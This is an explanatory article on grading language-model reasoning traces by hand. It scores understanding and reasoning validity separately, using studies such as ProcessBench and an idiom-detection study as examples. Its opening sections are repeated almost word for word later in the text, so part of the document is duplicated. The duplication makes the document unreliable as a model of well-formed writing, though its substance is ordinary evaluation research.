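# Labelling model reasoning traces by hand: separate ordinal scores for understanding and for valid reasoning

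## What is labelled, and why understanding and reasoning are scored apart

Many current large language models write a good deal before giving a final answer. They restate the question, recall facts, and try an approach and abandon it. Everything before the final answer is the reasoning trace, also known as the chain of thought. People can read the trace and grade it, much as a teacher marks the working in an exam script as well as the answer.

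One way to label reasoning traces by hand is to grade understanding and reasoning validity as separate facets of each trace. To grade understanding, the annotator (the person assigning the labels) judges whether the trace shows a correct grasp of the concept or expression the question depends on. Reasoning validity is whether the inferences in the trace follow from the premises it starts with.

Grading of this kind is slow and needs skilled readers. The easier alternative is to ignore the trace and count how often the final answer matches the gold label (the answer that a dataset records as correct). Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, observe that developers mostly report progress this way, even on tests presented as tests of reasoning. They object that quite different processes can produce the same answer. A model that must name the fallacy of treating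 missing evidence as proof may pick "appeal to ignorance" without reasoning, because the definition was in its training data. If the training data also included the test question itself, the model may just be reproducing that text.

### Right answers from wrong working

Better evidence comes from people who read the traces behind correct answers and looked for mistakes. *ProcessBench*, by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), reports that 51.8% of correct answers to olympiad-level problems came with flawed working. Lee and Hockenmaier cite *ProcessBench* in their survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025).

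Zheng and colleagues had twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families solve problems from four mathematics datasets. They then recruited annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics to find the earliest wrong step in each solution, if there was one. Three annotators had to agree on the verdict. If the first three did not, the team added a fourth and then a fifth, and it discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three agreed. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, 259 of the 500 solutions with a right final answer (51.8%) contained an error. The share was 32.2% on OlympiadBench, 18.8% on MATH and 3.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems.

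The figure is out of date, since it describes open models available in 2024. It comes from the worst of four datasets and includes any trace with even one bad step, under a broad definition of error that covers leaving out a necessary justification.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent count, based on 237 traces from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Of the 154 traces with a right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. Eight of these errors were in a line of reasoning that the model dropped or repaired, seven were in side claims, and seven were calculation slips that happened not to change the requested result. The argument for the answer itself failed in only two traces. In one of these, about a mute on a violin bridge, the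 model concluded that a quantity goes down because an amplitude falls. The question was about a resonance frequency, which the mute's added mass also lowers, so the answer was right.

Some of the drop from 52% to 16% is probably progress, but the comparison is poor because the subjects differ and Zheng and colleagues counted an omitted proof as an error, while Yeadon and colleagues did not. The newer count weakens the strongest version of the complaint, that right answers routinely have nothing to support them. For these models and questions, that happened twice in 154. A right answer with a mistake somewhere in the working is much more common, and you can't tell from the answer which traces have one.

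The base of the percentage also matters. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over a supplied text, 49.5% of the traces with at least one step that departed from the text still reached the correct answer. This is a share of flawed traces, whereas Zheng and colleagues reported a share of correct answers. The equivalent figure for Yeadon and colleagues is 24 of 107, or 22%. *GRACE* illustrates two ways a flawed trace can reach the correct answer. The model may rely on a memorised fact that happens to agree with the gold label, or it may correct the error a step later.

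The format of the question also has a large effect. According to *ReasoningFlow* (2026), most erroneous steps never feed into the final answer. Some models carried most of their errors through to the answer on open-ended competition mathematics, but far fewer on multiple-choice science questions. The suggested explanation is that a model choosing from a short list has a good chance of picking the right option anyway. Yes-or-no questions should be even easier to get right by chance. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models did very well when they only had to guess whether a proof was correct, but much worse when they had to justify the verdict in detail.

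A model can also reason correctly and still have its final answer marked wrong, because some gold labels are mistaken. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of the physics questions and judged the official answer wrong or unphysical in 16.

### One phrase, four traces

An example shows what a second grade adds. In idiomaticity detection, a model sees a sentence containing a phrase such as "off the hook" and must decide whether the phrase is literal or idiomatic there. Phrase Finder's *Off the hook* gives the main idiomatic sense as freed from difficulty, blame or an unwelcome obligation. A telephone receiver can also be off the hook, meaning that it is not resting on its cradle and no calls get through.

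*Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2024) presents a dataset for this task in which each phrase has the same wording in its literal and idiomatic uses. In older datasets, the wording often revealed which use was meant, as in "kicked the tin bucket", which is clearly literal. When the wording is the same, a model needs the context to tell the two uses apart. But half the sentences are literal, so a model can still get half of them right by always answering "literal". The smallest model tested called almost every phrase literal and was right about 50% of the time.

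In the invented sentence "Grandad left the phone off the hook, so nobody could get through all evening", the gold label is "literal". A trace may define the idiom correctly or incorrectly, and in either case it may use the context well or badly.

| Definition | Use of context | What the trace might contain | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Good | The idiom means freed from blame or a duty. Here a receiver is off its cradle, which is why calls fail. | Literal (correct) |
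| Right | Bad | The idiom means freed from blame or a duty. Nobody got through, so Grandad had escaped his callers. | Idiomatic (wrong) |
| Wrong | Good | The idiom means furious. Nobody here is angry, and a phone really can be off its hook. | Literal (correct) |
| Wrong | Bad | The idiom means furious. The sentence mentions an evening, and idioms never go with times of day. | Literal (correct) |

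Three of the four traces reach the correct answer, "literal". The other, which has the right definition but uses the context badly, would also have reached it if it had relied on the silly rule about evenings. Every combination of understanding and reasoning can therefore produce the right answer, so a scorer who sees only answers cannot tell them apart.

A model can reason validly from a misunderstanding of an idiom. Suppose the next sentence is "The inspector let Marcus off the hook with a warning", where the gold label is "idiomatic". A model that takes the idiom to mean "furious" may reason that Marcus has no cause for fury, that the idiom therefore does not fit, and that the phrase must be literal. Each step follows, but the false definition, which did not affect the answer in the telephone example, leads to the wrong answer here. A dictionary entry would fix this model's error, but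 it would not help a model that already knows the definition and misreads the context. I think this difference in remedy is a significant part of why the two scores are worth the trouble.

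## What is labelled, and why understanding and reasoning are scored apart

Many current large language models write a good deal before they answer. They restate the question, recall facts, and try and abandon approaches. Everything before the final answer is the reasoning trace, also known as the chain of thought. It is readable text, so people can grade it, much as a teacher marks a student's working as well as the final answer.

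In one method, a human annotator grades each trace separately on two facets, understanding and reasoning validity. For understanding, the annotator judges whether the trace shows a correct grasp of the concept or expression the question depends on. For reasoning validity, the annotator judges whether the inferences in the trace follow from its own premises.

Grading of this kind is slow and needs skilled readers. A faster and easier method is to ignore the trace and count how often the final answer matches the gold label (the answer that a dataset records as correct). Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that developers routinely report progress this way, even on tests described as tests of reasoning. They object that quite different processes can produce the same answer. A model asked to name the fallacy of treating missing evidence as proof may pick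 "appeal to ignorance" without reasoning, because the definition was in its training data. If the test question itself was in the training data, the model may just be reproducing the answer.

### Right answers from wrong working

Better evidence comes from people who read the traces behind correct answers and looked for mistakes. *ProcessBench* by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reports that 51.8% of correct answers to olympiad-level problems came with flawed working. Lee and Hockenmaier cite that paper in their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025).

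Zheng and colleagues had twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families solve problems from four mathematics datasets, then recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics to find the earliest wrong step, if any, in each solution. Three annotators had to agree on the verdict. If the first three disagreed, the team added a fourth and a fifth, and it discarded the solution if there were still not three in agreement. About 30% of solutions were discarded. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, 259 of the 500 solutions with a right final answer (51.8%) contained an error. The share was 32.2% on OlympiadBench, 18.8% on MATH and 3.5% on GSM8K, which consists of grade-school problems.

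The figure is now out of date, since it describes open models available in 2024. It comes from the worst of four datasets. Error was defined broadly enough to include leaving out a necessary justification, and one bad step anywhere made the whole trace count as flawed.

More recently, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 traces from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Of the 154 traces with a right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. Eight of these errors were in a line of thought that the model dropped or repaired, seven concerned side claims, and seven were calculation slips that happened not to change the requested result. The argument for the answer itself failed in only two traces. In one of these, about a mute on a violin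 bridge, the model concluded that a quantity goes down because an amplitude falls. The question was about a resonance frequency, which the added mass also lowers, so the answer was still right.

Some of the drop from 52% to 16% is probably progress, but the comparison is a poor one. The two studies cover different subjects, and Yeadon and colleagues did not count an omitted proof as an error, while Zheng and colleagues could. The newer count is evidence against the strongest version of the complaint, that models routinely reach right answers without any basis. For these models and questions, that happened in 2 of 154 cases. A right answer with a mistake somewhere in the working is much more common, and it is impossible to tell from the answer alone which traces contain one.

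The share also depends on whether it is calculated from flawed traces or from correct answers. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over a supplied text, 49.5% of the traces with at least one step that departed from the text still reached the correct answer. That is a share of flawed traces, whereas Zheng and colleagues reported a share of correct answers. In the data from Yeadon and colleagues, 24 of 107 flawed traces, or 22%, reached the correct answer. *GRACE* illustrates two ways this can happen. Sometimes the model uses a memorised fact that happens to match the gold label, and sometimes it corrects the error a step later.

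The question's format also affects how easily a model can reach the right answer without valid reasoning. According to *ReasoningFlow* (2026), most erroneous steps never feed into the final answer. For some models, few errors went unused on competition mathematics, but many more did on multiple-choice science questions, where a model still has a good chance of picking the right answer from a short list. Yes-or-no questions have the same weakness. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models did very well when they only had to guess whether a proof was correct, but much worse when they had to justify the verdict in detail.

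A model can also reason correctly and have its final answer marked wrong, because some gold labels are mistaken. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of the physics questions and judged the official answer wrong or unphysical in 16 of them.

### One phrase, four traces

Idiomaticity detection shows what a second score adds. In this task, a model must classify a phrase such as "off the hook" as literal or idiomatic in a given sentence. According to Phrase Finder's *Off the hook*, the oldest idiomatic sense is being freed from difficulty, blame or an unwanted obligation. A telephone receiver can also be off the hook, meaning it is not resting on its cradle and no calls get through.

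*Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2024) introduces a dataset for this task in which each phrase has the same wording in its literal and idiomatic uses. In older datasets, the wording often revealed which use was meant. For example, "kicked the tin bucket" is clearly literal. When the wording is the same, a model can only tell the uses apart from the context. Half the sentences are literal, so a model can still score 50% by labelling every sentence literal. The smallest model tested labelled practically all of them literal and was right about 50% of the time.

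The invented sentence "Grandad left the phone off the hook, so nobody could get through all evening" has the gold label "literal". A trace may define the idiom correctly or incorrectly, and may then use the context well or badly.

| Definition | Use of context | What the trace might contain | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Good | The idiom means freed from blame or a duty. Here a receiver is off its cradle, which is why calls fail. | Literal (correct) |
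| Right | Bad | The idiom means freed from blame or a duty. Nobody got through, so Grandad had escaped his callers. | Idiomatic (wrong) |
| Wrong | Good | The idiom means furious. Nobody here is angry, and a phone really can be off its hook. | Literal (correct) |
| Wrong | Bad | The idiom means furious. The sentence mentions an evening, and idioms never go with times of day. | Literal (correct) |

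Three of the four traces reach the right answer and get the mark. The fourth, which has the right definition but uses context badly, would also have ended at "literal" if it had used the silly rule about evenings. Every combination of good or bad understanding with good or bad reasoning can therefore reach the right answer, so a scorer who sees only the answers cannot tell the combinations apart.

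Suppose the next sentence is "The inspector let Marcus off the hook with a warning", where the gold label is "idiomatic". A model that thinks the idiom means "furious" may reason that nobody here is furious, so the idiom does not fit and the phrase must be literal. Each step follows, but the answer is wrong because the definition is false. The same false definition did no harm in the telephone example. Giving this model the correct definition would fix the error, but it would not help a model that already knows the definition and misreads the context. This difference in remedy is a good practical reason for keeping two grades.

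Models sometimes define a concept correctly but misapply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models then judged whether examples were instances of the concepts they had defined correctly, they were wrong in a little over a quarter of cases, compared with half for random guessing. These are older models, and they defined and applied the concepts in separate prompts, so the rates do not carry over to single traces.

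### What the two grades cover

In *Stands to Reason*, Phelps, Wilkens and colleagues (2025) graded idiom traces by hand, with separate ordinal scores for understanding and reasoning. They define understanding as the ability to give the expression's idiomatic meaning, and reasoning as the ability to use the expression and its context to decide whether it is literal or idiomatic.

Logicians have long made a similar distinction between valid and sound arguments. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The trace that takes "off the hook" to mean "furious" and reasons carefully from there is valid but unsound, though an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. The understanding score corresponds to whether one premise, the definition, is true, and the reasoning score corresponds to whether the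 argument is valid.

The fit is rough because context seldom settles a reading with deductive certainty, so annotators apply the softer standard of whether a step is reasonable. A trace can also start from a false premise that has nothing to do with the definition (say, that Grandad was out fishing), and it is unclear which grade to lower. The wording of the second facet also affects the grade. Annotators will mark down the careful argument about Marcus if they ask whether the trace succeeds in telling literal from idiomatic, but not if they ask only whether each step follows. Zheng and colleagues had a similar difficulty. They listed conceptual and logical errors separately but did not ask their annotators to tell them apart, because they thought the task intractable.

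Lee and Hockenmaier arrange the criteria in the wider literature under four headings:

- Factuality concerns whether the facts in a step are right. Its narrower form is groundedness, or agreement with the question and any documents supplied with it. If the document has Einstein born in 1879, a step with 1789 is ungrounded.
- Validity concerns whether a step is free of logical error, so that it follows from earlier steps or calculates correctly.
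- Coherence concerns whether earlier steps have supplied what a step needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if the 42 has come from nowhere.
- Utility concerns whether a step helps towards the correct answer. In the game of making 24 from four numbers, 5 + 7 = 12 is useful if it opens a route that works, such as 12 − 6 = 6 and then 6 × 4 = 24.

Reasoning validity matches the survey's validity criterion, with some coherence mixed in. Understanding is harder to match. Groundedness doesn't cover the meaning of an idiom, because the question doesn't supply it. That meaning falls under the other part of factuality, the model's own knowledge. Neither grade measures utility, which is appropriate if the aim is to judge the working independently of the result. A step can fail several criteria at once, and whether one evaluator can assess two of them needs to be tested.

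Here, "understanding" means evidence visible in the text. If a model handles a phrase perfectly but never defines it, the annotator has little to credit. A correct definition may also be weaker evidence than it looks, as Mancoridis and colleagues explain. Let *f\** be the correct interpretation of a concept, and *F* the set of interpretations that humans hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that any interpretation in *F* that gets them all right must be *f\**. Asking for a definition works as a keystone for people because people misunderstand concepts in few and regular ways. Someone who believes that a haiku runs 5-8-5, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A language model's interpretation may lie outside *F*, in which case a good definition doesn't show that the model grasps the concept.

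### Scales, graders and faithfulness

Both grades use an ordinal scale, whose labels have an order but no known distances between them. For example, the labels that Phelps and colleagues use for understanding include a partial definition and an accurate one, but the distance between those two is unknown. The written description that tells an annotator when a level applies is its anchor. An anchor can make a grade depend on the final answer as well as the reasoning. One scheme in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) rates the overall quality of a trace as strong, flawed or poor, and "strong" requires a coherent chain to the correct conclusion, so careful reasoning from a false starting point cannot earn it. The same scheme has a separate label for lucky guesses.

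Annotators may disagree, and a coefficient such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha measures how far they agree beyond chance. A single annotator may also show the halo effect, letting an overall impression, or the grade on one facet, influence the grade on the other.

An automatic grader is a program that scores traces in place of people. Lee and Hockenmaier describe several types, including critic models, which are language models trained or prompted to judge a trace, and process reward models, which are classifiers that give each step a numerical score.

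Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the process that produced the answer. The word has other uses. In *GRACE*, a faithful step is one that sticks to the supplied text, and Lee and Hockenmaier note that some researchers call invalid steps "unfaithful" when they lead to a right answer. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish faithfulness in the first sense from validity, since a trace may reflect exactly what the model relied on and still be wrong. A flawless trace may also have had little to do with the answer, and an annotator who has only the text cannot tell. Finding out requires experiments that alter the trace and check whether the answer changes.

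## The idiom study that scored understanding and reasoning by hand

Phelps and colleagues posted their study of idiom traces in August 2025. The version they published in May 2026 has one more author and the same labels, numbers and conclusions. The team mainly wanted to know whether language models detect idioms better when they write out their reasoning first. They also graded a sample of traces by hand to see where the models went wrong.

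The team tested five models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made by distillation, which here means training an existing open model on reasoning text from a much larger one, DeepSeek-R1. Four started as Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size), and the fifth as a Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion. All five date from early 2025 and are weak by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are no guide to current models. The grading design and the problems the team ran into are still instructive.

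Each model was prompted to predict whether the expression in a sentence was idiomatic or literal, and to reply with one of those two words. It was not asked to define the expression.

Writing a trace helped the larger models only a little. Phelps and colleagues measured performance with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each class equal weight however common it is. Averaged over four idiom datasets, the 14B, 32B and 70B models scored 0.017 to 0.035 higher than the base models DeepSeek built them from, which answered without a trace. The 7B model scored 0.167 lower than its base model.

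The team hand-graded traces from two of the datasets. They began with MAGPIE, a large collection of expressions in real English texts, because it has the widest range of idioms. Many of its items were faulty, including sentences that did not contain the expression, so they added DICE, the dataset in which each phrase has the same wording in both uses. From each model on each dataset they drew 15 traces with a correct final answer and 15 with an incorrect one, 300 in total. Three authors each graded every trace on both facets, giving 1,800 labels. Drawing equal numbers of right and wrong answers provides enough errors to study even for an accurate model, but the sample then has a much larger share of errors than that model normally makes.

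### The labels and their scores

Each facet has five labels, and each label carries a score.

| Facet | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | No definition | 0 |
| Understanding | Focus on single word | 0 |
| Understanding | Inaccurate definition | 0 |
| Understanding | Partial definition | 2 |
| Understanding | Accurate definition | 3 |
| Reasoning | Nonsensical reasoning | 0 |
| Reasoning | OK reasoning | 2 |
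| Reasoning | Good reasoning | 3 |
| Reasoning | Meta-reasoning (inaccurate) | 2 |
| Reasoning | Meta-reasoning (accurate) | 3 |

For understanding, the definition may be spread across the trace. For reasoning, "OK" means that the trace partly addresses the expression and its context, and "good" means that it contains mostly correct connections between them.

Phelps and colleagues use "meta-reasoning" for the rare cases in which the model fails to find the expression in the sentence and falls back on general knowledge of how people use it. Given the sentence about Grandad's telephone, for example, a model might overlook "off the hook" and argue that the phrase is usually figurative, so the answer is probably "idiomatic". The team does not explain whether "accurate" describes the remark about usage or the verdict that follows from it. The scores are also surprisingly generous. A trace that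 never locates the phrase and argues inaccurately from general usage still gets 2 out of 3, the same as OK reasoning, whereas an inaccurate definition gets nothing.

The team describes both sets of labels as five-point scales, but the five labels have only three distinct scores, 0, 2 and 3. The team chose these over a scale from 1 to 5 to emphasise the gap between inaccurate and accurate responses. Some labels share a score because the team thinks they describe different situations of similar quality. Leaving out 1 affects every average calculated from the scores.

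The three labels worth 0 for understanding probably do not describe traces of similar quality. A trace with no definition scores the same as a trace with a false one. In the telephone example, a trace with sound reasoning based on the receiver being off its cradle scores 0 for understanding if it never mentions the idiomatic sense. The problem is probably worst for literal sentences, which make up half of DICE, because the idiomatic meaning is irrelevant to them.

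The base models' scores are evidence that a model can handle these expressions without writing out what they mean. On DICE, the base version of the 32B model scored 0.873 with no trace, against 0.866 for the version that wrote one. An understanding score of 0 can therefore mean that the model couldn't interpret the expression, or only that its trace didn't state the meaning. Phelps and colleagues report averages, not how often each label occurred, so we can't separate the two cases in their results. They do say that the smaller models often gave an incorrect definition or failed to recognise the expression, so at least some of the zeros reflect a real failure to interpret it.

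### Scores by model size

Phelps and colleagues chart the average scores without printing the values, and describe the pattern in words. The 1.5B model scored low on both understanding and reasoning, and the researchers attribute most of its correct answers to chance. The 7B model scored higher on both. Its reasoning score was close to the larger models' scores when its answer was right, but closer to the 1.5B model's when its answer was wrong.

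The three larger models usually defined the expression accurately, even when they answered incorrectly. The 32B model had the highest understanding score, and the team later used it to write definitions for the smaller models' prompts. Reasoning scores varied more than understanding scores among the larger models, but were fairly high even for wrong answers.

It is tempting to conclude that small models don't know the idioms, while large models know them and sometimes misapply them. But the two smallest models also had a different history. Before DeepSeek trained them on reasoning text, they had been through an extra stage of training on about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical data. The larger models skipped this stage. The team ran the 7B model at each point:

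| Version of the 7B model | MAGPIE | DICE |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5 | 0.786 | 0.710 |
| After mathematical training | 0.482 | 0.507 |
| After DeepSeek's reasoning training | 0.626 | 0.462 |

A model of this size evidently handled idioms much better before the mathematical training. The poor definitions in the 7B traces may be due as much to that training as to the model's size. The hand grading can't separate the two causes because the original model produced no traces to grade.

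In the paper, Phelps and colleagues conclude that even the largest models struggle to use the expression and the context to work out the meaning. But in the doctoral thesis *Processing Semantic Outliers and Low Frequency Phenomena with Large Language Models* (2025), which includes the study as a chapter, Phelps takes the same labels as evidence that larger models define idioms accurately and "reason effectively about them". Both readings have some support, because the larger models' right and wrong answers differ more in reasoning than in understanding, yet the scores are fairly high in both groups. I think the thesis has the better case, given the state of the gold labels.

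### Wrong answers that were right

While grading, the annotators noticed that many answers marked wrong were defensible. They agreed that the gold label in these cases was incorrect or ambiguous. The table gives the number of such cases among the 15 answers marked wrong that were sampled from each model on each dataset.

| Model | DICE | MAGPIE |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0 | 0 |
| 7B | 0 | 1 |
| 14B | 6 | 9 |
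| 32B | 7 | 5 |
| 70B | 6 | 5 |

For the three larger models together, this is 38 of 90 supposed errors, or 42%. The number of distinct faulty sentences is probably lower, since several models' answers can differ from the same bad label, and the two datasets share some sentences.

Phelps prints three of the MAGPIE cases in the thesis. In one, the narrator turns in the saddle to point something out to a companion. The narrator is evidently sitting on a horse, but the gold label is "idiomatic". Another, which the annotators considered ambiguous, is a passage about calculating the break-even inflation rate.

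Errors of this kind are unsurprising given how MAGPIE was built. In *MAGPIE*, Haagsma, Bos and Nissim (2020) explain that a program extracted candidate phrases, mostly from the British National Corpus, and crowdworkers then labelled them. The gold label is the majority's choice. The crowdworkers were unanimous on about 79% of the 56,622 items. Haagsma and colleagues collected extra votes for the hard cases, but a majority vote still gives an ambiguous sentence a single label.

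DICE reuses some of these labels. For its literal half, Mi and colleagues had GPT-4 write new sentences and asked four people with university training in linguistics to check them. Agreement was very high (Cohen's kappa of 0.95). The figurative half came directly from MAGPIE and one other dataset, and Mi and colleagues don't describe a similar check on it. Most of the faulty DICE labels that Phelps and colleagues found were in this half.

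Phelps and colleagues stress that these proportions don't mean half of either dataset is faulty. An accurate model makes few real mistakes, so bad labels account for a larger share of its apparent ones. If 50 of 1,000 gold labels are wrong, a model that reads 94% of sentences correctly makes 57 real mistakes on the 950 correctly labelled items. It is also marked wrong on 47 of the 50 mislabelled items because it read them correctly. Of its 104 apparent errors, 45% are therefore valid answers. The share is 5% (25 of 500) for a model that guesses and 72% (49 of 68) for one that reads 98% of sentences correctly. Anyone who repeats the study with a stronger model will have to check the gold labels before interpreting the errors.

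The larger models are therefore probably more accurate than their scores indicate, as Phelps and colleagues argue. If 40% of all the 14B model's errors on DICE were valid answers, its score would rise from 0.863 to roughly 0.92. That estimate is generous, and with only 15 cases, an observed 40% is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 20% to 64%. The team also doesn't report how often a model misreads a sentence but is marked correct because the gold label is wrong in the same way.

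Bad labels also affect the hand-graded scores. The chart of averages covers all the "incorrect" traces, apparently including those whose answers the annotators accepted, which make up half of the 14B model's 30. If that model's correct answers and these accepted ones both averaged 2.8 for reasoning, and its real errors averaged 1.2, the chart would show 2.0 for incorrect answers, and the drop in reasoning quality would look half as large as it was. The larger models' fairly high reasoning scores on "incorrect" answers may come partly from answers the annotators accepted.

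### Does reasoning quality decide the answer?

Phelps and colleagues conclude that, for all the models, reasoning quality is the most prominent factor in whether the answer is correct. The faulty gold labels would tend to hide such a relationship, so the evidence may be stronger than it looks in that respect, though it is weaker in others.

The main problem is the definition of the reasoning facet. Phelps and colleagues count reasoning as valid if the model "successfully disambiguates" the expression in context. The model chooses between two answers, so successful disambiguation means choosing the right one. An annotator who follows this wording will give high reasoning scores to traces that reach the right reading and low scores to traces that don't, regardless of the steps in between. It is therefore close to a tautology that reasoning separates right answers from wrong ones.

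The labels themselves are less closely tied to the answer. A trace can make mostly correct connections and still reach the wrong verdict, so an annotator who relied on the description of "good" reasoning could give it a 3. It is unclear which standard the annotators applied.

The annotators may have been scoring whether the answer was right rather than how good the reasoning was. The 7B model scored 0.462 on DICE, which is no better than guessing. If its right answers there were mostly luck, the reasoning behind them should look about as poor as the reasoning behind its wrong answers. Yet its average reasoning score over the two datasets was much higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The whole gap could also have come from MAGPIE, where the model did better, or the model may have reasoned well about some DICE sentences and been consistently misled by others. Separate averages for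 the two datasets would have helped distinguish these explanations.

Defining reasoning without reference to the answer can produce a different result. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), three of the authors labelled 257 traces from tests of gender bias and defined correct reasoning as logical coherence. Correct reasoning was about equally common across answer types, and some coherent traces led to biased answers. This doesn't refute Phelps and colleagues, since a biased answer is different from a misread idiom, but it makes it harder to assume that good reasoning and good answers go together regardless of how reasoning is defined.

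Understanding also varied too little within each model to show much effect in these comparisons. The larger models defined most expressions accurately whether their answers were right or wrong, so their understanding scores could hardly differ between the two groups. The 1.5B model scored low throughout, and if its right answers were mostly luck, then reasoning didn't decide them either. Even if a model needs understanding to answer at all, a level of understanding that barely varies can't explain which of its answers are right. Between models, understanding looks much more important, because the models that define idioms well are also the accurate ones.

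The right and wrong answers also come from different sentences, which complicates the comparison further. The annotators noticed that the larger models tended to fail on the more nuanced examples, and nuanced sentences are harder both to reason about and to answer. Models may also write more when a sentence is difficult, which would fit the trace lengths. For the three larger models on MAGPIE and DICE, wrong answers tended to follow slightly longer traces, with correlations between length and correctness of −0.12 to −0.18. These correlations are weak, though, and the team found no consistent relationship between length and accuracy across all the datasets.

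The team probably had the data for a better test. They ran every model five times with different random seeds, so the same model should have classified some sentences correctly in one run and incorrectly in another. Grading those traces side by side would show whether the reasoning behind right and wrong answers differs when the sentence is the same. MAGPIE also records how much the crowdworkers agreed on each label, which could be a rough measure of difficulty.

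### Agreement between annotators, and what they could see

Three people graded every trace, so Phelps and colleagues could have measured how far the annotators agreed, but they report no agreement coefficient for either facet, even in the published version. They averaged the three scores, which hides disagreement. An average of 2 for understanding may mean that all three annotators saw a partial definition, or that two saw an accurate definition and the third saw none. The boundary between OK and good reasoning seems especially uncertain, because it depends on what each annotator takes "partially" and "mostly" to mean.

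The team also doesn't state that the annotators were blind to which model had written a trace or to whether its answer was correct. They noticed faulty gold labels while grading, so they could presumably see them. People tend to judge a decision more harshly when they know it turned out badly, and the same may apply to a chain of reasoning. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) found a related bias in language models acting as graders. They often missed or excused flawed steps in solutions with a valid answer, but not in solutions with an invalid one. Knowing the model's name could matter too, particularly for annotators who also wrote the study about model size and may expect the 70B model to do better than the 1.5B one.

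The name is easy to hide, but correctness is much harder to hide in this task because anyone who reads the sentence can usually tell whether the phrase is literal, and so whether the trace got it right. A partial solution would be to grade the definition first, with the sentence and final verdict removed, and grade the reasoning in a separate pass.

Phelps and colleagues present the grading as an initial step. They think the split between understanding and reasoning is useful, but acknowledge that a more fine-grained evaluation might be more useful. It could cover, for example, whether a model is logically consistent and whether it hallucinates (presents invented information as fact). Logical consistency is a large part of what reasoning validity ordinarily means. If it still needs its own label, the existing reasoning score is better understood as a measure of whether the model reached the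 right reading of the phrase.

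## How other hand-labelling studies divide and scale the judgement

Phelps and colleagues graded whole traces on two facets, used ordinal labels, and apparently let annotators see the final answer. Other teams have made each of these four choices differently, and some of their choices would fix problems in the idiom study.

This section compares five studies. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Medical Questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2022) checked traces from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, for the skills that a medical exam requires. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) built REVEAL, a dataset for testing automatic checkers of reasoning. The other three studies appeared in September and October 2026. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) used questions that require combining several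 facts from supplied passages. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models stop reasoning when the prompt asks for the answer alone. *RECAP* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training models that answer questions about images.

| Study | Facets | Unit | Scale | Hidden from annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liévin and colleagues | Reasoning, knowledge, reading comprehension | Whole trace | Six marks, each present or absent | Nothing reported |
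| Jacovi and colleagues | Relevance, support from a source, logic | Single step | Unordered labels | Source passages, in the logic task |
| Chu and colleagues | Soundness of steps, fit to the question, support for the answer | Single step, then whole trace | Yes or no, with a reason for each unsound step | Model's name, and both answers until the later passes |
| Lei and colleagues | Relevance, kind of text | All text before the answer | Five ordinal levels, and five categories | Everything except the question and the text |
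| Kang and colleagues | Grounding in the image, coherence, trust | Whole trace | Forced ranking of three traces, and 1 to 5 for trust | Gold label and training method |

### Successes and failures in the same trace

Liévin and colleagues used questions from the US medical licensing exam. They thought a good answer needed three skills: reasoning, recalling knowledge that the question does not supply, and reading the question correctly. One medical expert, a co-author, read 50 traces and noted, for each skill, whether the trace showed at least one success and, separately, at least one failure.

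| Mark | Right answer (16 traces) | Wrong answer (34 traces) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning step | 15 | 20 |
| Correct recall of knowledge | 14 | 22 |
| Correct reading | 16 | 29 |
| Incorrect reasoning step | 2 | 29 |
| Incorrect or insufficient knowledge | 4 | 25 |
| Incorrect reading | 1 | 17 |

A trace could earn both marks for the same skill. Of the 34 traces with a wrong answer, 20 contained a correct reasoning step and 29 contained an incorrect one, so at least 15 contained both. With a single ordinal score for reasoning, the expert would have had to balance the good steps against the bad and give these traces a middling score, the same as a trace in which every step is vague. But in the mixed trace, the model can reason about the patient and goes wrong at a point that a reader can find.

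Presence marks do not record severity, so an argument with one slip gets the same mark as one that fails completely. The marks also depend on length, because a longer trace has more chances to get each one. The sample traces from InstructGPT are a paragraph or two long. Annotators would probably find at least one good step and one bad step in almost every trace of several thousand words, so the marks would no longer distinguish between traces.

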